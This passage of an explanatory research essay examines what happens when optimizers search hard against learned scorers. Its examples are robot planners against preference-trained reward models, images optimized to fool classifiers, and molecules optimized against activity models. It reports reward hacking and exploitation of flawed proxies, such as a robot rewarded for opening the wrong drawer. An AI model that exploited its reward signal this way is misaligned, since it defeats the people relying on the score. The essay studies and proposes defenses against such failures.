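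In later experiments with a version trained on real robot data, the planner searched somewhat harder. In two of them, it used the cross-entropy method to choose where on a table the robot's hand should end up, comparing 30 candidates in each of five iterations. The planner found the right picture in all four pointing tasks. When it had to push a cube of a given color, it moved the correct cube at least 3 cm in 153 of 300 trials and never moved the wrong one. For picking up and placing objects, it chose among 16 candidates. Li and colleagues tuned how often the planner replanned, how far ahead it looked and how many video frames it used, but not how many candidates it compared.

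A harder search might have more to exploit when the goal is a sentence than when it is an image. An ordinary video of a robot picking up a banana is unlikely to match the sentence perfectly, so some other scene could score higher than success, which is the situation Turner described. The differences between scores can also be small. From one camera, the planner correctly chose a banana as "the yellow object" by 0.105. From the opposite camera, where the banana looked small and was in shadow, it chose the wrong object by 0.002.

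To test for exploitation, an experimenter could let the cross-entropy method search over complete arm movements instead of recorded ones, and run it for more iterations while the simulator records where each object ends up. Encoding the real videos of the winning plans would then show whether the planner had exploited its representation of the goal or, as on Wall, its dynamics.

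## A robot planner that searches against a learned scorer

On the Wall task, the planner failed because its world model made wrong predictions, not because its objective was faulty. Bakshi and Bose ruled out wrong predictions by having their planner predict with the same simulator that then carries out its actions. If harder search makes the outcome worse, either the scorer is at fault or the planner has a weakness that would show up even with a perfect scorer.

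The scorer is a reward model like those in the chatbot experiments, but it judges robot behavior. Engineers already use such scorers to train robots and to choose among possible actions. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 ways of judging robot behavior and finds little work on how hard a robot can optimize a learned scorer before the score stops reflecting how well it does the task.

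### The planner and its scorer

In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm has to open a drawer. The planner starts from a *cloned policy*, a network that imitates 10 scripted demonstrations of the task. At each step, the program works out what the cloned policy would do over the next 20 steps, makes 256 copies of that plan, adds random noise to the actions in each copy, and runs them all in the simulator. The scorer rates every step, and a plan's score is the sum of its ratings. The planner gives each plan a weight proportional to

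exp(score / λ),

averages the 256 plans using these weights, carries out the first action of the average, and starts again. This is MPPI, the second search method in the Wall experiments. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, used it to race a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track.

The temperature λ sets the search strength. If one plan scores 1 point higher than another, it gets 40% more weight at λ = 3 and about 10⁴³ times as much at λ = 0.01. At the lower temperature, the top plan usually takes nearly all the weight. Bakshi and Bose call λ = 3 gentle search and λ = 0.01 hard search. At very high temperatures, all plans get equal weight, so the planner averages noise without searching.

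To train the scorer, the researchers collected pairs of 50-step recordings, some from the demonstrations and others from the cloned policy with varying amounts of added noise. Each pair had a label indicating which recording was better. The scorer takes the robot's state and action at each step as input, and training fits it to the Bradley–Terry model, which converts a difference in total score into a probability. If one recording scores 2 points higher than the other, the model gives an 88% chance that the labeler will prefer it. A label of "can't tell" counts as 50%.

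Most labels were synthetic, made by a program that compared the true returns and preferred the better recording in 86–88% of pairs. The two researchers also labeled some pairs, watching the clips side by side in random order. On the pairs they could decide, they agreed with the true ranking more than 97% of the time.

The true return is the task's built-in reward, summed over the whole episode. The scorer never receives it, so it is an independent check. In the perfect-scorer control, the planner maximizes the built-in reward itself.

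### What harder search did to the drawer

| Planner | True return | Runs in which the drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 898 | 10 of 10 |
| Equal weights (no search) | 852 | 10 of 10 |
| Perfect scorer, hard search | 1,090 | 10 of 10 |
| 500 synthetic labels, gentle search | 707 | 18 of 20 |
| 500 synthetic labels, hard search | 504 | 11 of 20 |
| 300 human labels, gentle search | 851 | 20 of 20 |
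| 300 human labels, hard search | 216 | 0 of 20 |

Hard search can improve on the cloned policy when the scorer is perfect, so the search method isn't what keeps the drawer shut. With 500 synthetic labels, even gentle search did worse than no search. With human labels, gentle search was harmless, but the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs at every temperature of 0.1 or below. Adding the second researcher's labels, for a total of 500, did not help.

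More labels eventually made search safe on this task. With 2,000 synthetic labels, the true return rose from 899 under gentle search to 948 under hard search. Bakshi and Bose measured the distance d between the planner's weights and equal weights as the square root of the KL divergence. The change in true return roughly followed ad − bd², the same form Gao and colleagues found for chatbots. On the drawer, the initial slope a was negative with few labels and became positive at around 1,200. Below that number, the true return is highest with no search, so a gentler temperature only limits the damage.

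Synthetic labels did not produce the same recovery on a second task, in which the arm slides a plate. Hard search scored 436 with 500 synthetic labels and 319 with 2,000, compared with 1,111 for the cloned policy and 1,139 for the perfect scorer.

A stronger optimizer performed worse with the learned scorer. The researchers replaced MPPI with a version of the cross-entropy method inspired by *UBP2* (2026), which favors plans with uncertain rewards because trying them yields informative labels. It was the strongest of the optimizers with the perfect scorer, but with the learned scorer it opened the drawer in 2 of 10 runs and never completed the plate task, where its return was 68. Its performance still collapsed when the researchers removed the preference for uncertain plans, so that preference was not the cause.

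### Exceptions

Search against the learned scorer helped on a third arm task, opening a window. The return was 295 without search and between 375 and 392 with hard search, however many labels the scorer had. Adding noise to the cloned policy's plan did little harm on this task, and the scorer more than made up for it. Most of the states the arm passed through were unlike the labeled data even without search, so reaching such states isn't enough to cause exploitation.

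The researchers also tested two simulated walking robots, using labels from crowd workers. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, harder search cut the true return from 480 to 262 with the learned scorer but raised it from 884 to 980 with the perfect one. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, harder search cut the return with both scorers, from 468 to 356 with the learned one and from 575 to 396 with the perfect one. The planner looks only 20 steps ahead, and with harder search the robot usually fell over later in the episode. The returns with the two scorers then differed by 40 points, less than the standard error of the difference. The Hopper result is therefore very weak evidence of exploitation, although the learned scorer's results alone would look like clear evidence of it.

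A larger experiment suggests that these reversals may be common but not typical. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a robot policy proposed up to 75 short action sequences at a time in 60 simulated tasks, and a second simulator with deliberate errors in its object positions or physics chose among them. Going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered safety violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. When the second simulator was accurate, the figures were 49.8% and 4.5%. The flawed simulator therefore produced about half of the accurate one's gain in safe completion and a fifth of its reduction in violations.

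Averages like these can hide large losses. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda, its success rate fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. But Khattar and colleagues picked this example because it showed the effect, and each figure comes from only 10 runs.

### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

Before using a scorer, engineers usually test it on labeled pairs that they kept out of training. The drawer scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels got 88% of these right. The one trained on 300 human labels got 97%, the highest accuracy of any scorer in the study, but it was the worst one to plan with.

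The planner has to compare 256 slightly different versions of one plan, whereas the held-out pairs compare recordings that often differ a lot. Bakshi and Bose therefore measured the correlation between score and true return for the planner's own proposals at states along the cloned policy's path. The correlation was 0.07 for the 500-label scorer. If the scores and returns are normally distributed, this means the scorer put 52% of pairs of proposals in the right order, compared with 50% for random guessing.

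The usual checks can also make a scorer look worse than it is. On the labeled data, the Hopper scorer's ratings of individual steps correlated only 0.08 with the true reward. On the planner's proposals, the correlation was 0.66, which corresponds to ordering about 73% of pairs correctly.

The human labels failed for a related reason. The researcher who labeled the 300 drawer pairs could not decide on 55 of them, mostly because the recordings were too similar. To test whether this mattered, Bakshi and Bose retrained the scorer with labels based on true returns. With all 300 pairs in the right order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did equally well with 55 random pairs removed. When they instead removed the 55 undecided pairs, the drawer never opened. Labeling mistakes and the smaller number of pairs can't explain this, so the scorer must have needed the order of the close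 pairs. A test that counts only decided pairs leaves out the comparisons that matter most to a planner.

Similar failures occur when a robot trains against a learned scorer instead of planning with it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained scorers on more than 50,000 preferences each. The scorer for a robot that feeds a patient ranked 97.6% of held-out pairs correctly. A policy trained to maximize its score succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so the scorer had learned to reward movement toward the back of the head. It rated a spoon behind the patient's head above one in the mouth. On a task where the robot scratches an itch, the scorer's accuracy was 92.8%, and the trained policy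 succeeded about 1% of the time.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used 13 reward models to train each of several chatbots. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the chatbot's improvement was below 0.4, even for accuracy measures that ignored harmless mistakes. They concluded that judging a reward model requires considering the model that will train on it.

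Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *CriticHack* that a scorer can pass a second common test, raising the success rate, while still rewarding the wrong thing. They used a scorer that watches video to train a robot to open the middle drawer of several. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of the task raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6 points, which was within the margin of error.

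This scorer ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. Most failures were obvious because the robot achieved very little, and these made the scorer look accurate. It had apparently learned to recognize a robot opening a drawer, but not which drawer the instruction meant. This resembles the worry about an AI whose concept of a diamond also covers cut glass. But success was still rising, so this isn't self-exploitation as defined here. A test that counted only successes would have missed the problem.

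Luo and colleagues could predict this failure from the robot's behavior before training. Under gentle optimization, a kind of outcome becomes more common if it scores higher on average than the outcomes it can replace. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so training should make both successes and wrong-drawer failures more common. The rule was correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. One prediction was that a robot would learn to stack the wrong cube in one arrangement of the objects. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in two others.

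A scorer therefore has to be tested on the planner's own proposals. One such test may not be enough, because a planner that follows the scorer reaches new states. In every setting where Bakshi and Bose found exploitation, except HalfCheetah, the scorer ranked proposals less accurately at states reached by hard search than at states reached by the cloned policy.

### How far the score can mislead

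Bakshi and Bose derived a limit on the harm a scorer's errors can do at any one step. For N proposals, let Jᵢ be the true return of plan i, Ĵᵢ its score, and eᵢ = Ĵᵢ − Jᵢ the scorer's error. Let wᵢ be N times the planner's weight on plan i, so every wᵢ equals 1 without search.

The true gain from searching is the average return under the planner's weights minus the average under equal weights:

Δ = (1/N) Σ (wᵢ − 1) Jᵢ.

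The apparent gain, Δ̂, is the same formula with Ĵᵢ in place of Jᵢ. Subtracting one from the other gives

Δ̂ − Δ = (1/N) Σ (wᵢ − 1)(eᵢ − ē),

where ē is the average error. Subtracting ē changes nothing because the terms wᵢ − 1 add up to zero. An error that raises every plan's score equally therefore does no harm. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average product of two lists of numbers by the sizes of the lists, then gives

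|Δ̂ − Δ| ≤ σₑ · s.

Here σₑ is the standard deviation of the errors across the proposals, and s is the square root of the average of (wᵢ − 1)², which measures how far the planner has moved from equal weights. The true gain therefore differs from the apparent gain by at most σₑ times s. The worst case occurs when the scorer overrates each plan in proportion to the extra weight the planner gives it.

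Suppose the scores of 256 plans follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the planner averages the best 128 plans, s is 1 and the apparent gain is about 0.8, so the planner is sure to gain if the error spread is below 0.8. If it picks the single best plan instead, the apparent gain is 3.5 times as large, about 2.8, but s is 16 and the possible error is 16 times as large, so the planner is sure to gain only if the error spread is below 0.18.

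The same inequality shows when no gain can be guaranteed. The apparent gain is at most σ_Ĵ · s, where σ_Ĵ is the standard deviation of the scores. If the error spread is at least σ_Ĵ, the possible error is at least as large as the apparent gain for every choice of weights, so the safest choice is not to search.

Preference labels don't fix the units of the score, so the errors depend on the scale chosen for the true return. With the best-fitting scale, σₑ = σ_Ĵ √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between score and true return across the proposals. A planner can then guarantee some gain only if ρ is positive. In the example, averaging the best 128 plans is sure to help if ρ is above 0.6, but picking only the best plan requires ρ above 0.98 for the same guarantee. At the drawer scorer's correlation of 0.07, some gain is guaranteed, but it is only about a thousandth of a standard deviation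 if the scores are normally distributed.

Huang, Block and colleagues had already used a looser bound of this kind for language models in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). They proved that choosing the best of N answers with an imperfect reward model eventually makes the answers worse, and that penalizing s² avoids this. Bakshi and Bose proved that penalizing s² also gives a planner the best possible guarantee. With this penalty, a plan's weight grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, instead of exponentially. The planner lowers the temperature until λs equals the error spread.

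The guarantee is cautious because real errors are rarely arranged in the worst way. Bakshi and Bose tested the rule at 2,042 states, giving it the true error spread. It never lost, and its average gain ranged from 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations of the true return, depending on the task and scorer. Ordinary hard search gained more on average in 10 of the 13 settings, but at its worst state in each setting it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations. A robot that replans at every step has many chances to reach such a state.

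The bound also covers only the average return of the weighted plans over 20 steps, but the robot carries out one action of an averaged plan and then plans again from wherever it ends up.

### Two patterns of exploitation

Bakshi and Bose investigated how the planner went wrong by applying the scorer to the episodes the robot carried out under gentle and hard search. If harder search raises the scorer's estimate but lowers the true return, the planner has reached states that the scorer overrates. This happened on the drawer task with synthetic labels. In one recorded episode, the arm moved to a corner of the workspace that never appeared in the training data and stayed there.

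On the plate task, and on the drawer task with human labels, the scorer's estimate fell along with the true return. The planner chose plans with high scores, but the resulting episodes scored low. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as an optimizer's curse that repeats at every step. The planner picks a plan partly because errors inflate its score, carries out the first action, and then switches to another plan before the predicted reward arrives. In one episode with human labels, the hand made a pulling motion about 10 cm short of the handle.

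Whether the second pattern counts as self-exploitation depends on which score the experimenter records. The planner maximizes the scores of its plans, so searching harder over the same set of proposals always favors plans with higher scores. The score of the finished episode can still fall. An experimenter who recorded only the episode score would see both curves go down and might conclude that the search was broken, so it is worth recording the plan scores too.

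Bakshi and Bose also added up how much better the weighted plans truly were than the average proposal over a whole drawer episode. The total was +632 with the perfect scorer, −151 with 500 synthetic labels and −373 with human labels, so the plans favored by the learned scorers were worse than average. On the plate task, the total stayed positive. The chosen plans were better than average over the next 20 steps, but their first actions left the arm in a worse position for the rest of the episode. The perfect scorer did well with the same short lookahead, so the lookahead alone can't explain the problem. Bakshi and Bose present the two patterns as their reading of the data and don't claim to have proved the mechanisms.

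### Repairs

| Planner at hard search or with a calibrated temperature | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 504 (11 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) |
| Cautious ensemble | 801 (10 of 10) | 261 (1 of 10) | 406 (8 of 10) |
| Calibrated temperature | 840 (50 of 50) | 852 (50 of 50) | 959 (50 of 50) |
| Cloned policy alone | 898 (10 of 10) | 898 (10 of 10) | 1,111 (10 of 10) |

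The *cautious ensemble* uses five scorers trained from different random starting points and subtracts their disagreement from their average score. It helped on the drawer with synthetic labels, where the planner reached unfamiliar states that the scorers disagreed about. It did little in the other two cases. Scorers trained on the same labels share many mistakes, and their disagreement underestimated the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8.

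The calibrated temperature is set using the bound. Someone ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, and the share that the scorer orders the same way gives an estimate of ρ and therefore of the error spread. That estimate limits how hard the planner searches. With human labels, the limit was so low that the planner did not search at all. The calibrated temperature was the safest repair, but it did worse than the cloned policy without any planning on all three arm settings in the table, and worse than ordinary hard search on the window task.

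These calibrations ranked the pairs by their true returns, which a robot outside a simulator would not have. When the researcher who had labeled the training data ranked them instead, the planner relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it barely searched and succeeded every time. If the scorer has learned a mistake from its labeler, that person's rankings won't reveal it. Both researchers also marked about 70% of the pairs as ties, which made the scorer look better than it was because the remaining pairs were the easy ones. Correcting for the ties brought the planner's success with the first researcher's rankings back to 10 of 10.

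Labeling the planner's own behavior helped most. In *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026), El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues had proposed collecting new comparisons from the trajectories a controller produces when guided by the current scorer. Bakshi and Bose tried this on the drawer with the same budget of 500 synthetic labels. They trained a scorer on 250 of the original pairs, let the planner search against it, and spent the other 250 labels on pairs from the resulting episodes. Hard search then scored 834 instead of 504. Combined with the cautious ensemble, it scored 975 and opened the drawer in all 10 runs, about as well as with 2,000 ordinary labels. That is 77 points above the cloned policy, or 40% of the improvement the perfect scorer achieved.

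This was one round of relabeling on one task. Without the ensemble, the drawer still stayed shut in 2 of 10 runs, and a planner that searches against the improved scorer may find errors that the new labels didn't cover. The result shows that the original failure wasn't simply caused by too few labels, since the total number of labels stayed the same.

Filtering out bad plans is less promising if the filter relies on the same predictions. Khattar and colleagues allowed only actions that their flawed simulator predicted to be safe. As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75, the number of decisions that led to an unsafe action rose from 95 to 161, because a larger set contained more actions that wrongly looked safe. Luo and colleagues instead changed the video that the scorer received. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't mention back where it had started,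 rendered the video again and scored the new version. The robot then got no credit for opening the wrong drawer, and training no longer made this failure more common. The method needs no labels, but someone has to know which objects matter, and the training has to take place in a simulator.

### The scorer is not the planner's own concept

Bakshi and Bose trained their scorer separately, on a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons. The planner's predictions came from a simulator, which has no learned concepts, and its proposals came from a cloned policy that shared only some training data with the scorer. An image-based scorer, also a separate network, did even worse under hard search, opening the drawer in 1 of 10 runs despite 87% accuracy. The study shows that a planner can exploit a learned objective when its predictions are perfect, but not that it would exploit a concept its own network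 had learned in order to predict the world.

Such a concept could be more reliable, because the network would have formed it from much more data than a few hundred labels. But its errors might coincide with those of the world model, which could make it less reliable. If the network confused two kinds of object, it might both mispredict what happens to them and misjudge the result. This could not happen with a perfect simulator, because it makes no prediction errors.

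The bound still applies if the score comes from a probe on the planner's own activations, because the derivation doesn't depend on where the errors come from. An experimenter could measure ρ for the probe in the same way, by running the planner's proposals in a simulator and comparing each plan's probe reading with its true outcome. The measurement would have to include states that the planner reaches when it searches hard, where most of the scorers in this study performed worst.

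## Optimizing an image until a network sees a cat

The drawer-opening scorer learned from a few thousand comparisons at most. Image classifiers learn their concepts from a million or more photographs. An experimenter can test those concepts without a planner by changing a picture until the network's score for "cat" is as high as possible. One commenter proposed this test in an online debate about how closely an AI would have to learn human values. If the image that a classifier rates most cat-like also looks like a cat to people, by analogy the future that an AI rates best might be fairly good.

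The commenter was thinking about *adversarial examples*, pictures altered so slightly that people don't notice, but which a classifier labels as a different object. They prove that the classifier's concept of a cat differs from ours, but the differences might be so rare that only an adversary deliberately searching for them would find one. A planner that just searches for the highest score might never encounter them. The test would show whether ordinary maximization leads to errors of this size.

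### Gradient ascent on an image

Experimenters usually look for such an image by gradient ascent. For each number in the image, they use calculus to work out how much the cat score would change if that number rose slightly. They then nudge every number in the direction that raises the score, and repeat. The network's weights stay fixed.

Optimizing an image is a much stronger search than trying random changes. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights drawn from a normal distribution centered on zero. Moving every number by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises the score then changes the score about 310 times as much as moving each number by the same amount up or down at random typically does.

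An adversary uses the same method but starts from, say, a picture of a dog and keeps the total change too small to see. Someone who wants the most cat-like image can start anywhere and continue for as long as the score rises. Neither algorithm contains any intention to fool the network.

### Near-certain labels for unrecognizable images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran a version of the test on AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They mostly used simulated evolution instead of gradients. A program kept the highest-scoring image so far for each category. It repeatedly copied one of these images, mutated the copy, and replaced the stored image in any category where the copy scored higher.

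When each pixel mutated separately, the median confidence across categories was 22% after 20,000 generations, although 45 categories had an image that scored at least 99%. The researchers then used a second encoding, which computes each pixel's color from its position and so favors symmetry and repetition. The median rose to 88% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs, but the images were still mostly unrecognizable. Gradient ascent reached 99.99% confidence and also produced mostly unrecognizable images.

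Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to produce recognizable images, not to fool the network. The second encoding could produce such images. Visitors to a website had used it to breed pictures by picking the ones they liked, and AlexNet often gave these pictures labels related to the names people had chosen. This is roughly equivalent to the perfect-scorer control, since the image generator was the same but people did the selecting.

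Many of the evolved images contained features of the objects they were classified as. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had orange on blue. AlexNet had learned to distinguish a baseball from 999 other things, so an image could score highly without the rest of the ball. Repetition also helped, as the network's confidence often fell slightly when the researchers removed extra copies of a repeated element. We would expect this sort of exaggeration if Turner's argument is right.

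Retraining on the fooling images, labeled as a new class, gave mixed results. On a handwritten-digit classifier, 15 rounds made no difference. On the photograph classifier, one round cut the median confidence from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network also classified 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the website as "fooling", so it had learned to recognize the generator's style. A different optimizer might fool it as easily as before.

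### What constraints add

*Feature Visualization* (2017) describes how researchers learned to produce recognizable pictures by gradient ascent. Without constraints, the method produces mostly noise and fine repeating patterns, although traces of what the network detects usually appear if the optimization runs long enough. Researchers reduce the noise by penalizing differences between neighboring pixels, or by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image between steps so that fragile patterns no longer raise the score. They can also search only among images that a separate generator network can make. The most restrictive option is to skip optimization and pick the highest-scoring photographs from a collection.

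These constraints make the pictures more recognizable partly by supplying information that the classifier may lack. If a generator helped make a convincing cat, the whiskers may have come from the generator, so the picture is weak evidence that the classifier's own concept is sound. Real photographs can also expose errors. For example, one neuron that seemed to detect dog fur also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar color and texture.

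The role of the generator also bears on a well-known argument for optimism. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay on adversarial examples, recounts Katja Grace's observation that image generators have no trouble producing realistic faces. They don't forget the nostrils, as a programmer writing a definition of a face might. But a generator produces typical faces, whereas a planner looks for whatever scores highest. Bayes' rule shows the difference:

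p(image | cat) ∝ p(cat | image) × p(image).

A classifier learns only the first factor on the right. If it gives a noise pattern a cat probability of 0.9999 and a photograph 0.95, maximizing that factor selects the noise. Multiplying by the second factor, which measures how common such images are, would select the photograph. Nguyen and colleagues suggested this remedy, but the generative models of 2014 couldn't handle images as varied as AlexNet's. In a planner, the remedy would also penalize plans to do something new, because they lead to uncommon outcomes. It would have helped little on the Wall task, where the predictions for the failing plans already looked ordinary.

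### Classifiers trained against attack

Another approach is to improve the classifier. In ordinary training, the network's weights are adjusted to minimize its average loss L(x, y), a measure of how badly it labels image x when the correct label is y. *Adversarial training* instead minimizes the average of

max L(x + δ, y), over all changes δ no larger than ε.

At each training step, a program searches for the small change to an image that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns to give the altered image its original label.

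Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, found that gradient ascent on a robust classifier produces recognizable images without a generator or a smoothness penalty. They started from blurry random images with the typical colors and layout of a category, and took 60 steps while keeping the total change below 40, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels. Two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130 on this measure. The starting images and the limit on changes therefore helped make the results recognizable.

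Another demonstration started from photographs and raised the limit to 300, which barely constrains the search. The classifier had nine broad categories, including cats. After 500 steps, the images still resembled their target categories. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the commenter's test. The result was favorable, but the evidence is examples in the paper, not a test with human viewers.

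Santurkar and colleagues' images beat those of BigGAN, a leading generator at the time, on the Inception Score, a standard measure of image quality that rewards images another classifier labels confidently (259 against 233). They did much worse on another standard measure, which compares generated images with real ones (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). The researchers' explanation is that their images are in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers as well. A second classifier's confidence is therefore a poor check on images optimized against the first.

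The robust classifier labeled 45% of photographs correctly, compared with 57% for AlexNet. The comparison is loose because the networks and optimizers differed in other ways. Still, as with the drawer scorers, the more accurate scorer was not the better one to optimize.

Robustness doesn't correct a wrong concept. Santurkar and colleagues trained one robust classifier only to tell horses from zebras. When they used it to turn zebras into horses, it seemed to treat blue sky as a sign of a horse, and the conversion failed. Where the concept is better, a robust classifier can improve a generator's output. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used a classifier's gradients to steer a generator that builds images from noise. With the same random seed, a robust classifier gave better images than an ordinary one.

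People have long disagreed about how far adversarial training can go. In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would keep "squiggles", unusual inputs that they label wrongly, and that more computing power alone would not remove them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* says later results suggest that Christiano may be right. A commenter replied that the training needs a list of the changes an attacker may make and correct labels for the altered inputs. A slightly altered image can safely keep its old label, but nobody has an equivalent rule for the futures that a powerful planner might bring about.

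### Matching a real image

Even when a planner aims at a goal image, as in DINO-WM, other images can have nearly the same encoding. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for such images in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a network's activations on a natural image at one stage of processing, then adjusted white noise until it produced nearly the same activations. All later stages of the network respond to the resulting image, which they call a *model metamer*, much as they do to the original, and the final label is the same.

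People then assigned each metamer to one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. For ten object-recognition networks, five of them trained on especially large datasets, people's accuracy fell as the matched stage got later and was near chance at the last stages. Metamers from networks trained without category labels were about as hard to recognize, which is relevant to DINO-WM because its encoder also learned without labels.

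Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognize, while training with random changes of the same size did not. Late-stage metamers were still harder to recognize than natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognizable metamers. Robustness is logically separate from having recognizable metamers, because it requires the network's label to stay the same when an image changes in ways that people ignore, whereas recognizable metamers require people's label to stay the same when an image changes in ways that don't affect the network. A planner exploits failures of the second requirement, where the network gives a label that people would reject, so resistance to small attacks is an incomplete test of a concept.

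Other networks also usually failed to recognize a standard network's late-stage metamers, and the metamers they recognized more often were also easier for people to recognize. Many of the errors are therefore specific to one network, so checking with a second model can help catch them, as researchers do with optimized molecules. This check is less effective if the images are optimized against the checking models too. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to raise the average confidence of three different networks, they still reached at least 90% in 231 of 1,000 categories.

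### Which images the optimizer can reach

With an ordinary classifier, an optimizer that controls every pixel tends to produce noise. If it can only choose among photographs, it will usually pick one of a real cat. A planner in a household robot can move the furniture but can't set each pixel of its camera image separately, which rules out most noise patterns. It can also arrange scenes that nobody has photographed. Its options grow with its abilities, since a robot with a printer could hold a fooling image up to its own camera.

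An experimenter could measure how the search space affects the result by maximizing one network's cat score over all pixels, over a collection of photographs, and over simulated scenes that a robot could create. If the pixel search were the only one that ended without a cat, the network's concept of a cat would have serious errors, but this robot could not exploit them. If the search over simulated scenes also ended without a cat, the errors would matter for planning.

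An experiment that starts from noise can't show the true outcome getting worse, because the image contains no cat to begin with. A more informative experiment would start from a photograph of a cat, raise the network's cat score in stages, and ask people at each stage what they see.

### What people can check

A picture shows a cat if people can see one in it, so human recognition is close to being the true outcome here, but for other goals it is only a measurement of the outcome. People might mistake cut glass for diamonds just as the network does, and viewers can't tell from a picture of a smiling crowd whether the people in it are flourishing.

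Informal impressions aren't enough, even for pictures. Feather and colleagues often couldn't predict the results of their experiments by looking at examples. Having people choose among 16 categories also makes badly distorted images seem more recognizable than they are, since a few surviving features may be enough for a good guess. Passing the metamer test proves little by itself, because a network that merely copied its input would have perfectly recognizable metamers without recognizing anything. *MAME* describes a method that uses people's perceptual judgments to explore metamers. If those judgments guide the optimization, other people have to check the result.

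Optimization can also mislead biological vision. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) designed image changes to disrupt neurons in the visual systems of primates, and found the neurons about as susceptible as the units of adversarially trained networks. This doesn't show that the whole animal would be misled, but a related experiment tested what people reported seeing. According to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo optimized image changes of size 30 or less against robust classifiers. These changes also altered how people categorized the images, while random changes of size 30 had no effect. People saw each image for at most 0.8 seconds, so they might have done better with more time.

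Human recognition is therefore a better check on an ordinary classifier than on a very robust one. When an ordinary classifier labels noise as a cat, people can see that it isn't one. As a network's concept comes closer to ours, its remaining errors are more likely to be ones that people share.

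## Checking optimized molecules with separately trained models

To find out whether a molecule will block a protein, a laboratory has to make and test it, which costs too much for the thousands of candidates in a computer search. Drug designers therefore train a model on molecules that laboratories have already tested, search for new molecules that the model scores highly, and often check the results only with another model.

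Checking optimized molecules with a second model works only if that model doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues designed an experiment around this problem in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (2019), and other researchers later disputed what it showed.

### One score to maximize and two to watch

Renz and colleagues used three small public datasets, each of molecules that laboratories had tested against one protein. The EGFR dataset had 842 molecules, 40 of them active against the protein. The DRD2 dataset also had 842, with 59 active, and the JAK2 dataset had 667, with 140 active.

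They randomly split each dataset into two parts with the same proportion of active molecules. They trained one model on the first part, and the search maximized this model's score, the *optimization score*. A second model, trained on the same part with a different random seed, gave the *model control score*. A third, trained on the other part, gave the *data control score*. All three were random forests, collections of decision trees that each classify a molecule as active or inactive. A molecule's score is the share of trees that classify it as active.

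If a molecule has a high optimization score but a low model control score, the high score must come from a quirk of the forest that gave it, because both forests learned from the same molecules. If the data control score is low, the high score may instead depend on which molecules were in the first part.

Renz and colleagues tried three search methods, including a genetic algorithm that mutates and recombines molecules. The optimization score kept rising, while both control scores leveled off at much lower values and sometimes fell. The new molecules also resembled the first part of the data more than the second. They concluded that the search was exploiting biases of the model and its data, and suggested ending the search when the control scores stop rising.

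Chance can produce some of the gap between two forests trained on the same data. If half of all possible trees would classify a molecule as active, the share in a forest of 100 trees typically differs from half by about 5 percentage points. The search favors molecules that the first forest overrates by chance (the optimizer's curse), and the second forest is no more likely to overrate these molecules than others.

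### Disagreement before the search

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, tested how well the three models agreed on ordinary molecules. They set aside 10% of each dataset, trained the models on the rest and compared their scores on the held-out molecules. The held-out set for EGFR had only about 84 molecules, perhaps four of them active, so they enlarged each held-out set tenfold with close chemical variants. They didn't need to know whether the variants were active, because they were only comparing scores.

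The models disagreed even on held-out molecules, which no search had selected for their scores. Among the held-out molecules with the highest optimization scores, the data control score differed from the optimization score by about 0.3 on average. On EGFR, the top molecules had optimization scores between 0.5 and 0.6 and data control scores below 0.2. A search that found more molecules like these would therefore produce a large gap between the two scores without exploiting anything unusual.

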